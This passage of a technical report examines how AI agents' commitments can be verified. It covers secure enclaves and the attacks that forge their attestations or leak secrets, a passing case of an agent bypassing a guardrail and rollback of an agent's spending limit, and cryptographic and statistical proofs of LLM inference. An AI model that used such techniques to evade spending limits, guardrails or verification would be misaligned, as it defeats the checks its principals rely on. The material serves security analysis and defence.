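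The private agent could also bypass the guardrail if a flaw let it run its own commands inside the enclave. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text, such as prompts. Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, through OpenRouter, so the attestation showed that the public program had requested a safety check, but users had to trust OpenRouter to use the right model.

Attestation is more useful for rules that ordinary code can apply exactly. For example, a program can refuse any payment above 100, or to any account except the provider's, and neither rule depends on a guess about what is safe. If the code is correct and every payment goes through it, the agent can't break either rule, whatever the language model outputs.

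### What attested code leaves open

If the hardware or the attested program also hashes an AI model's parameters, the client knows which neural network is running but not what it will do. The client can test the same network if it is public, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its prompts and stored memories. The agent may also react badly to a message that nobody tested. Leskelä adds that understanding how an agent makes decisions doesn't necessarily let others predict what it will do in a particular negotiation, especially if it is more capable than they are.

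Many agents also depend on models and tools that run elsewhere. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public document for each agent that lists its components and how to verify each one. Calls to an outside model are verified with a notarised record of the connection, similar to TLSNotary's. These calls typically took less than three times as long as ordinary ones. The user still has to trust the service to run the model it advertises.

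The person who runs the machine, whom Grigor and colleagues call the host, can also choose which results others see. Suppose the inventor hosts the enclave, and the buyer's agent has a 10% chance of badly overpaying in each session. If the inventor can cancel and restart for up to 20 sessions, the chance of getting at least one such offer is 88%. The inventor can submit that result with a valid attestation, and the enclave will have deleted the other sessions. A smart contract can prevent this by accepting a result only from the one session that both sides registered beforehand.

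The host can also switch the machine off, so an attested program works best with an escrow and a deposit, which refund the client and penalize the provider if nothing arrives.

Restoring an old state, known as a *rollback attack*, is harder to notice. The hardware protects an enclave's working memory, but a program often has to save its records to an ordinary disk. Suppose an agent may spend 500 a day and has already spent 400. The host could restart it with an encrypted file saved that morning, and the agent would think it still had 500 to spend. Encryption doesn't help, because the old file is genuine. To detect the rollback, the agent could record a counter on a blockchain each time it saves, then compare it with the counter in the file when it restarts. Oasis Sapphire, the enclave-based blockchain on which Austgen and colleagues built their wallet, has its own protection against rollbacks.

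Finally, an attestation doesn't show what else the owner is running. A provider's agent may promise not to sell the client's cleaned dataset to a competitor, and its code may prevent it from doing so. But if the owner copied the data before loading it into the enclave, a second agent can sell it. Leskelä similarly notes that an agent that lets others inspect it may already have set something in motion. Promises about money are easier to protect, because a second agent can't spend what is already in escrow.

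## How far must the chip makers be trusted?

An attestation can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. In 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. A provider with one of these keys could send the client a valid report for the honest data-cleaning program while running a different program or none at all.

### What no report can show

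Even a client that makes every check on a report relies on the maker for five things.

1. Nobody but the chip uses the signing key. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that the maker knows either this key or the secret behind it, so the maker's copy has to stay safe too.
2. The chip has no back door. Outsiders can check this only in part. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, gave up on analysing one of Intel's safeguards because Intel doesn't document it.
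3. The firmware has no flaw that lets in the machine's owner.
4. The maker learns when somebody has broken a key, and revokes it quickly.
5. No government forces the maker to hand over keys or sign a false report.

Government pressure is the hardest of these to assess. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, points to national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. The engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they ship, and that a government could demand those too, but calls this speculative. A government could forge an attestation report with the key alone, but it would also need help from whoever runs the machine to read a client's data.

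### Three attacks on memory

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory chips. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and can watch or alter the data passing between them.

The WireTap attack worked against Intel SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They used forged attestation reports to obtain the keys that protect private contract data on two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret. They also showed that an operator on Crust, a storage network, could fake proofs that it was storing files.

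The Battering RAM attack used hardware that cost under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the research team works. Its interposer redirected memory traffic, which let the researchers read and change memory protected by Intel's SGX. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they could falsify attestation, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Battering RAM also bypassed the fixes AMD and Intel had issued for BadRAM, an earlier attack that used $10 equipment.

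*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended WireTap to DDR5 memory and the newest server processors, and extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The attacker needs control of the operating system and physical access to the hardware, both of which the server's owner has. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes, while the Ritual engineer says it takes about 15.

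An extracted key works on any computer. Chuang and colleagues used one to run GPU jobs without protection while presenting a genuine Nvidia report from somebody else's machine. Putting the GPU's report inside the TDX report was supposed to prevent this, but it can't if the attacker can sign TDX reports. They also broke the guarantees of BuilderNet, which assembles Ethereum blocks, and of applications that use dstack, a tool for running software in TDX. On AMD processors, they extracted ECDSA signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets use ECDSA signatures, so an agent's wallet key could leak in the same way.

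### Equal data, equal ciphertext

All three attacks exploit the same design choice. The encrypted value *C* in memory depends only on the encryption key *k*, the memory address *a* and the data *m*:

*C* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *m*).

The key stays the same while the machine runs, so storing the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program repeatedly stores either "pay" or "refund" at one memory address. Someone watching the memory sees two scrambled values and can't decrypt either. But if a payment follows every time one of them appears, the observer can soon read each decision as the program makes it. WireTap and TEE.fail applied this idea to programs signing messages, where the intermediate values depend on the signing key.

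The processor also can't distinguish current data from old data, because a ciphertext saved earlier and put back at the same address still decrypts correctly. An attacker can therefore roll back an agent's spending record in memory as well as on disk. SEV-SNP detects a hypervisor that tries to restore old contents, but Battering RAM worked below the level of that check. DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, has a similar effect on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. Its interposer costs under $200 and silently discards updates to memory, so the processor keeps reading old data, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

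The remedy is to include a value *n* that changes with every write:

*C* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *n*, *m*).

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did this, but Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave it up to extend encryption from 512 megabytes of memory to a terabyte.

### Attacks that need only software

The Fabricked attack, published in April 2026, requires no physical access. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's startup firmware, both of which AMD treats as hostile in its threat model. The attacker misdirects traffic inside the processor during startup, which leaves SEV-SNP's protection incomplete even though the system reports no problem. Schlüter and colleagues could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric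 to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

AMD accepted Fabricked as a flaw and issued patches for three generations of processors, but only eight months after the researchers reported it in August 2025. During that time, anyone else who had found the flaw could have used it. Researchers published other software attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious host can break SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees when a common performance feature is on. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) demonstrated an attack that tricked AMD's security processor into writing values the attacker chose. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported on Mior, an attack that can also forge SEV-SNP reports. AMD listed one fix dated August but planned to give server makers the remaining firmware only in December.

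Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay, an attack on Intel's TDX that lets a malicious host reconstruct what users type to a language model in a TDX virtual machine. The host watches which parts of memory the program uses as it converts each word into a number, and can identify the word from the pattern without decrypting anything. The conversion happens on the main processor before the GPU receives the text, so protecting the GPU doesn't prevent the attack. It worked on all three generations of Intel server chips that the team tried.

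Another flaw is in the connection rather than the chip. *Attested TLS* combines an attestation with the web's usual encryption to show a client that its connection ends inside an enclave. In a relay attack, an attacker opens a session with a genuine enclave and reuses details from it in a second session with the client. The attacker, now between the client and the enclave, can read both sessions. Sardar (2026) reports in *Intra-handshake.fail* a relay flaw with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked, and says that three draft internet standards are vulnerable.

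Sardar stresses that the attack needs no physical access. Sakurai argues that a well-designed protocol puts a hash of the enclave's own certificate in the report, so a relay works only if a private key has leaked. He assumes that only a physical attack could leak one, which seems too optimistic after Fabricked. The exchange described for the dataset job, in which the report contains a hash of the enclave's public key, has the same safeguard and also depends on the matching private key staying secret.

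### False reports and leaked secrets

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Main result | Can the attacker forge a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | The machine and its software | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | Yes |
| Battering RAM | The machine and its software | About $50 | Control of protected memory | Yes |
| TEE.fail | The machine and its software | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation keys, secrets from SEV-SNP | Yes, for Intel |
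| Fabricked | The machine's software and firmware | None | Control of SEV-SNP memory | Yes |
| TDXRay | The machine's software | None | Users' text | No |
| Relay in attested TLS | The connection | None | A conversation meant for an enclave | No, it misuses a genuine one |

A forged report destroys the commitment, because the client no longer knows which program it is dealing with. A leak leaves the program's rules in force. If a provider used TDXRay on the dataset job, it might read the client's medical records, breaking the promise to keep them secret, but the program would still clean the data and release it for the promised 100.

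The distinction doesn't matter when the leaked secret is a key, because a thief with an agent's wallet key can spend the money without going through the program. TDXRay also recovered an encryption key in a standard test, though the encryption method used was one known to leak information through memory. A program that only enforces a spending limit has fewer secrets that can leak than one that also holds the wallet key.

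### What the makers say they protect against

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the interposer attacks work. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing its own 2021 paper, which put such attacks outside the scope of its memory encryption. It said the encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers and none against altered or replayed data. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise announced no plan for a fix.

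Makers normally list a flaw in a public catalogue and release an update, and a client can then refuse machines that haven't installed it. WireTap and TEE.fail have no entry in such a catalogue. A client that requires current firmware and checks the list of revoked keys will therefore accept a report signed with a key that the provider has extracted from its own server.

Intel also excludes leaks through shared hardware from its threat model, a category that includes TDXRay. Fabricked falls inside AMD's threat model, which may be why AMD patched it but not TEE.fail. Anyone who relies on an enclave needs to check both what its maker promises and what it excludes.

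### When the owner makes the promise

The makers' position is reasonable in the business they designed these chips for. A hospital that rents a server from Google mainly wants to keep out hackers and dishonest employees. Google has guards, cameras and biometric locks, and it would lose far more by stealing the hospital's data than it could gain. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer whom the Ritual engineer quotes, says a single whistleblower could destroy such a business.

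In the dataset job, the attacker is the provider, which owns the server and can tamper with it undisturbed for as long as it likes. Forging a report lets it keep the 60 that honest work would have cost. The researchers' attack on Crust was this kind of fraud, in which an operator collects rewards for storage it doesn't provide. A patch for a software flaw is little help unless clients refuse older firmware, since a provider that profits from the flaw won't install the patch voluntarily.

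If the attack costs $1,000 and the provider gains $60 on each job, the provider recovers the cost on the seventeenth job and profits from every forged report after that. The client can still inspect the data, but then it is relying on spot checks and deposits again. With a 10% chance of catching a cheat, it must require the same deposit of 500 as it would without an enclave.

Attacks on larger systems offer much better returns. Earlier research put the cost of tapping memory at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with used equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. They describe BuilderNet as handling millions of dollars a month. They could obtain Secret's master key from a single machine, and Secret's tokens were worth $57 million in total. The researchers stole nothing from users in their tests, and an attacker couldn't have stolen the whole $57 million, but a small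 fraction of it would have paid for the equipment many times over.

Secret Network was exposed because all its validators shared one master key. If 100 operators hold the same secret and each has an independent 1% chance of attacking its own machine, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Adding operators therefore makes a secret less safe, but it makes the result of a public calculation more reliable, because one honest operator running the same calculation is enough to reveal that the others have lied.

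The price of an attack also affects how to interpret Stephenson and colleagues' estimate that enclaves could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. They assumed that the operators were companies with $7.5 billion each to lose, whereas an anonymous provider who can physically tamper with the hardware has nothing comparable at stake.

### Keeping the machine out of the provider's hands

The simplest remedy is for the provider to rent a machine from a cloud company that has no stake in the deal. The provider then can't attach an interposer or replace the firmware, and it usually doesn't control the hypervisor. But both agents have to trust the cloud company's staff and physical security, and any government that can give the company orders.

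The client also needs proof that the machine is in the cloud company's data centre, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't contain. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the three largest clouds. Google's TDX reports carried no signature from Google, so someone could run Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a way to link reports to its own machines. Microsoft adds a signature, but outsiders can't confirm that the software supervising its virtual machines matches the published source. Amazon signs its own Nitro reports, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against an Amazon employee with access to the hardware.

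Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets any organisation vouch for a machine. The organisation reads the processor's unique number from a genuine report and signs a certificate containing that number. The client later checks that the number in the provider's report matches one in a certificate. A provider with a stolen key can't use it with a certificate for a different chip, because the chip maker's own certificates tie the key to the number of the chip it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

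The organisation that certifies the server has to be independent of the provider, because a provider's certificate for its own server is worthless to the client, however well the cryptography works. The organisation also has to keep the machine locked away and withdraw the certificate when it sells the machine. TEE Anchor doesn't protect against anyone who gets physical access while the certificate is valid. Sakurai works for Acompany, which developed the tool.

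Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are a similar scheme for its own processors. In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several organisations verify where machines are and record the results in a shared register. New entries need a majority vote, so a single dishonest member can't add a machine. But visiting sites and voting take more work than signing a certificate.

The Ritual engineer found that every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so. Secret, for example, now admits machines hosted by Microsoft automatically and requires approval for others. One reader of the essay asked whether this meant that enclaves don't work and everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer replied that the problem is specific to machines an attacker physically controls. For a job worth 100, trusting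 a large cloud company is probably sensible, and the enclave still keeps the provider from changing the program, but it no longer removes the need for a trusted third party.

### Using several makers at once

Another approach is to divide a secret among enclaves from different makers, so that breaking one kind of chip isn't enough to expose it. The messaging service Signal already protects users' recovery data this way. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to services that run for years. A committee of enclaves holds shares of the secret, periodically replaces them with new ones, and expels machines that the makers have revoked. An attacker who steals one share before a replacement and another after it can't combine them.

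A committee of 3*t* + 1 machines is safe as long as an attacker controls at most *t* of them at a time. With four machines, *t* is one, and any two shares reveal the secret. Xu and colleagues assume each kind of enclave requires a separate exploit. Their prototype uses Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, an enclave technology from the Chinese maker Hygon. But SGX and TDX rely on the same Intel signing enclave, which is why TEE.fail defeated both. If a committee of four had one SGX machine and one TDX machine, that attack could reveal the secret.

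To survive the failure of any one maker, a committee can have at most *t* machines from each. Three makers would then supply at most 3*t* machines, one fewer than the committee needs, so it must use at least four makers. That is hard to arrange with current server chips. Arm's version, for example, wasn't yet available in production hardware when Sakurai tested his tool. Chips from different makers can also share a weakness, as DDRop affects both Intel and AMD. A physical attacker still has to reach each machine separately, so it helps if independent organisations host the machines.

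With TeeDAO, the client has to trust that too few makers and hosts will fail or collude at the same time to compromise the committee. TeeDAO also relies on the makers to report broken chips promptly, because the committee uses their revocation lists to decide which members to expel.

### Revoking keys and changing the hardware

Revocation works well once somebody has reported a problem. The signing keys change with each security update, so after a patch for a flaw like Fabricked, clients can reject reports signed with the old keys. But a provider that has secretly extracted its own key won't report it. If the maker discovers the theft a month later, revoking the key prevents new deals but doesn't recover money that escrows have already paid out. A contract on a blockchain also has to trust whoever posts the maker's latest revocation list there.

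| Remedy | What it adds to the list of the trusted |
|---|---|
| A neutral cloud | The cloud company, its staff and governments with power over it |
| Endorsement by an organisation | The organisation's honesty, security and records |
| Several makers | Enough of the other makers and hosts |
| Revocation | Whoever finds and reports broken keys, and whoever passes on the list |
| New memory encryption | Nobody new, but the maker has to build it correctly |

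Better memory encryption would remove the shared cause of the interposer attacks without adding another party. Intel already offers part of this in recent Xeon processors, which have an optional mode that checks whether memory has changed. Intel recommends the mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but it can't stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic, as in TEE.fail. Intel has also said that no software update can change how existing processors encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues say that combining the stronger encryption with a terabyte of memory needs more research. The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to build open hardware that outsiders can inspect and that would resist physical attack, even by its owner. One component, a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it, is itself a four-year research programme.

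## Can cryptographic proofs replace trust in hardware?

Suppose two agents agree that the provider will clean the dataset with a language model of 32 billion parameters. The provider could save money by secretly using a much smaller model, and the client might not notice. An attestation that the provider used the agreed model would convince the client only if it trusted the chip. With a cryptographic proof, the client could check this mathematically, no matter who owns the machine.

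### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the provider multiplies A by B and reports the result C:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The client could repeat the multiplication, but the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker test in the 1970s. The client picks a random vector *r*, say (1, 1), and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. Here B*r* is (11, 15), so A(B*r*) is (41, 93), and C*r* is also (41, 93).

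A wrong answer can pass by luck. If the provider reports [[20, 21], [43, 50]], its two errors cancel when *r* is (1, 1), and both sides are again (41, 93). With *r* = (1, 0), the two sides are (19, 43) and (20, 43), which reveals the error. If the client randomly sets each entry of *r* to 0 or 1 with a coin toss, a wrong C fails each test at least half the time, so it passes 20 tests at most about once in a million. The provider must not know *r* in advance, or it could choose errors that cancel.

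Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method, while one test takes at most three million. But the client needs A and B to run the test, and B may contain the provider's secret weights. The test also checks only matrix multiplication, and a neural network also performs other operations.

### From a neural network to a proof

A *zero-knowledge proof* overcomes both limits. It shows that somebody carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual building blocks, which fit together roughly like this.

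1. The provider commits to the model's weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them. One method is to hash the weights in pieces, then hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left. The provider can later prove that a piece belongs to the fingerprint, but it can't replace the piece.
2. It writes the model's additions and multiplications as equations between whole numbers.
3. It handles other operations with tables of permitted inputs and outputs.
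4. It runs the model, commits to all the intermediate values, and produces a proof that they satisfy the equations and appear in the tables.
5. The client checks the proof against the fingerprint, its own request and the answer.

The equations use arithmetic modulo a prime, where counting restarts at zero when it reaches the prime. Modulo 7, for example, 10 and 3 are the same number, so a careless design would let the provider report 3 when the right answer is 10. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by proving limits on the size of every value. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 540 million, safely below the paper's prime of about 2.1 billion.

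The tables are for *non-linear* operations, such as replacing every negative number with zero. According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), these operations often account for most of the proving work if the provider has to express them as equations. With a table, the provider only has to prove that each input-output pair it used, such as (−3, 0) or (5, 5), is in the table. A table covering every 24-bit input would have almost 17 million rows. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a way to split large inputs into parts of 5 to 12 bits. Two tables for 12-bit parts have only 8,192 rows in total.

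Many of the equations contain very long sums, because every entry in a matrix product is a sum. The *sumcheck* protocol lets the client check a sum without adding it up. Suppose the provider claims that 1, 3, 4 and 10 add up to 18. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy* gives these four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The provider adds *f*(*x*, 0) and *f*(*x*, 1), leaving *x* open, and sends the result, 5 + 8*x*. The client checks that the values for *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 18, which they do (5 + 13).
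2. The client picks a random *x*, say 3, for which the formula gives 29.
3. The provider sends *f*(3, *y*), which is 7 + 15*y*. The client checks that the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 add up to 29 (7 + 22), then picks a random *y*, say 5, for which the formula gives 82.
4. The provider uses its commitment to prove that *f*(3, 5) really is 82.

To claim a total of 20, the provider would have to send a formula other than 5 + 8*x*. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula is almost certain to give the wrong value at the client's random *x*. The provider must then defend another false claim in the next round, and so on until a check against the commitment exposes it. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion numbers takes only 30 rounds.

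In practice, the provider gets the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can't choose them freely, and the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later without talking to the provider.

A compact proof doesn't automatically keep information secret. Allen and colleagues note that people in cryptocurrency often say "zero-knowledge" when they only mean that a proof is compact. Hiding the weights takes extra steps, which some of the newest systems leave out.

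### What a proof costs

In 2024, zkLLM first produced such proofs for models with 13 billion parameters. Two systems from November 2026 go much further. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and Solberg built Sable at MoonMath.ai.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 13 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active at a time |
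| Text covered | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time on one GPU | 803 seconds | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |
| Proof size | Under 0.2 MB | 141 MB | 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

A *token* is a word or part of a word. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Solberg's comparison of the two systems. Checking a proof takes about 19 seconds for Sable and 21 for FlashProve on one processor core or thread, with no GPU. FlashProve also needs 39 minutes of preparation per model, which covers about 16 million requests.

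Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though it runs on a newer GPU and doesn't hide the weights. According to Anthropic's report, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model that FlashProve uses. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model but hasn't published its code.

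Proving is still far slower than running the model, partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers. It takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as its own software takes to compute them. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as standard software for running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving training is slower still. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

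If the provider's entire cost of 60 were GPU time for the model, proving all the work with Sable would add at least 2,460 to the cost of a job worth 150. Proving one important decision is much cheaper. Suppose the escrow pays if an agreed model reads a 4,096-token sample of the data and judges it clean. Solberg puts the cost of a proof for that much text at 6.4 cents.

The escrow contract couldn't check the proof itself, however, because 141 MB is far too large for a blockchain transaction. One remedy is *recursion*, in which a second, much smaller proof shows that somebody checked the first one correctly. Solberg has built only parts of this for Sable. Until the rest exists, the agents have to trust an outside checker to report the result, as they would any other oracle.

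It is easier to prove that ordinary code ran correctly than to prove the same for a large neural network. Jolt, the system Jolt Atlas builds on, produces such proofs for programs written for a standard type of processor. If a short public program can test the dataset for blanks and duplicates, the provider could prove that its file passes without showing it to anyone.

### The trouble with rounding

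Language models normally use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. If only three digits are kept, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are handling at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but one can change a word of a reply, and every later word may then change too.

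Sable and FlashProve avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so there is exactly one right answer. The replacement sometimes ranks a different token as most likely. Sable's did so at 13.7% of positions in a test on Qwen2.5-32B, and FlashProve's did so at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. This may have little effect on quality, since Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

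The provider can't run the ordinary model and prove its answers afterwards with FlashProve, because FlashProve's whole-number model can produce different tokens. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model at every position. This is unsurprising, because if each token has a 7% chance of differing, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout.

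The client should also check what a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token per request. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard than an exact match, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. FlashProve also doesn't cover the random choices that make a model's answers vary. Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices, which depend on a number supplied by the client. But Solberg warns that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

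With either system, the client still trusts some people and some code. The fingerprint has to belong to the right model. Anyone can recompute it for a public model, but for a secret one the client relies on whoever vouches for it. The code could also have bugs. FlashProve proves its protocol correct with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the fast checker most clients would use has no such guarantee. The fast checker did agree with the slower one on every test proof.

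### Computing on data that nobody sees

These proofs can hide the provider's weights from the client, but they don't hide the client's medical records from the provider, which needs them to run the model. An enclave is supposed to hide the records. *Multiparty computation* can hide them without special hardware, by dividing the data among several machines so that no single machine can read it.

Suppose the secret is 42 and all arithmetic is modulo 100. The client picks a random number, say 77, for the first machine and gives the second machine 65, because 77 + 65 is 142, or 42 modulo 100. Each number alone is random and reveals nothing about the secret.

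The machines can add two secrets without learning either. If the other secret is 30, with shares of 12 and 18, the first machine adds 77 and 12 to get 89, and the second adds 65 and 18 to get 83. Together these make 172, or 72 modulo 100, which is 42 + 30.

Multiplication is harder. To multiply the secrets *x* and *y*, the machines start with shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product. They reveal *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, which look random, and use

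*xy* = *de* + *db* + *ea* + *ab*.

Each machine can compute its share of every term on the right that isn't public. But the machines have to exchange messages to find *d* and *e*, and non-linear operations need many such exchanges. If producing one token took 1,000 exchanges in a row between machines 20 milliseconds apart, the machines would spend 20 seconds waiting. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes communication as a large part of the overhead of running language models this way.

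In a private cleaning job, the client's records and the provider's weights would each be split between two machines. If two outside companies ran the machines, neither company could read the records or the weights alone, but together they could read both. Designs with more machines can tolerate collusion among a fixed number of them. If the client and the provider each ran one machine instead, each could protect its own secrets by refusing to collude, but the client would have to do a large share of the work it wanted to hire out.

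Secrecy doesn't guarantee a correct result. In the simplest protocols, a machine that changes its share from 89 to 90 changes the answer from 72 to 73, and nobody notices. Stronger protocols detect this but add overhead. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms* proposes building a low-overhead check on the model's answers from private inference.

Agents may find multiparty computation more useful for small calculations. Before agreeing on a price, the client could enter its limit of 150 and the provider its cost of 60, and both would learn only that a deal is possible. Comparing two numbers takes far less communication than running a language model this way.

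### Two providers and a referee

If the client can find several providers, it can give two of them the same job and accept the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong without redoing the whole job.

Suppose the job has 1,024 steps, and each provider has committed to a hash of its data after every step. The referee first compares the hashes after step 512. If they match, the results diverged later, so the referee checks step 768 next. Otherwise it checks step 256. After ten comparisons it has found the first step on which the providers disagree. Both accept the data that went into that step, so the referee runs this one step itself to see whose result is right. An honest provider always wins, so only one provider needs to be honest for the correct result to be accepted.

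*Verde* (2025) adapts this method, called refereed delegation, to machine learning. Rounding would make two honest providers with different GPUs disagree, so Verde includes a library, RepOps, that makes their results identical.

The method takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it at least doubles the work. In the dataset trade, two providers would spend 120 in total, which cuts the joint gain from 90 to 30. The client could instead order a second run for one job in ten, at an average cost of 6 per job. This spot check would have a 10% chance of catching a cheat, so the provider would again need a deposit of 500.

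Both providers also see the client's data, and if they belong to the same owner, they can return the same wrong result. *Verde* lists finding honest, independent providers as a practical challenge, along with paying them for the original work and for their part in disputes. It leaves turning the referee into a smart contract for future work. This is difficult because Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

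### Checks that usually catch a cheat

Statistical checks cost even less. They look for signs that the right model produced an answer, without trying to establish every step.

TOPLOC uses a model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of some of these with its reply. A checker that has the same model runs it on the finished text and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. Solberg describes the result as approximate and statistical. SVIP instead trains a small network to perform a test task on the activations, so that activations from a different model tend to give wrong results.

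Because machines running the same model round differently, TOPLOC has to accept small differences. If two GPUs running the promised model can differ by 0.5% on some measure, the checker has to allow at least that much. A provider that compresses the model slightly and changes the measure by only 0.3% would then pass. A much smaller model would differ far more and probably fail.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to all its intermediate values and then reveals a few, along randomly chosen paths through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, although the provider had to send about 3.4 MB. In the same comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run and 2.4 seconds to check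 it. The faster method works only if a different model produces clearly different intermediate values.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) reports similarly low overhead. Its commitments and checks added about 1% to a 10-second run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampling to cryptographic proofs, proving only some pieces of a run, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Sampling is good at catching a provider that has replaced the whole model, since nearly every value will be wrong, but bad at catching one that has changed a single step. If a run has 160 pieces and the provider has to prove 5 chosen at random, the chance of picking a single tampered piece is about 3%.

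The provider must also be unable to influence the sample. If it faked half of the 160 pieces, a random sample of five would miss all the fakes about 3% of the time. If the sample depended only on a hash of the provider's own commitment, the provider could keep making harmless changes to the commitment until it got a sample that missed the fakes, which would take about 34 attempts on average. A random number that becomes public only after the provider has committed prevents this.

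### The routes side by side

| Method | What it shows | Whom the client trusts | Extra cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | A known program ran | The chip maker and whoever has the machine | Usually under 20% | Hides data from the owner, apart from leaks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model gave this answer | Whoever vouches for the fingerprint, and the checking software | 41 to 94 times the normal computation in the newest systems | Can hide the weights, but the provider sees the data |
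| Multiparty computation | In its simplest form, nothing | Enough of the parties not to collude | High, largely from communication | Hides data and weights from every party |
| Refereed recomputation | An honest provider would get the same result | At least one provider, and the referee | At least one extra run | All the providers see the data |
| Statistical checks | The right model probably ran | The checker and its threshold | About 1% for commitments, more if the checker reruns the model | The checker usually needs the model |

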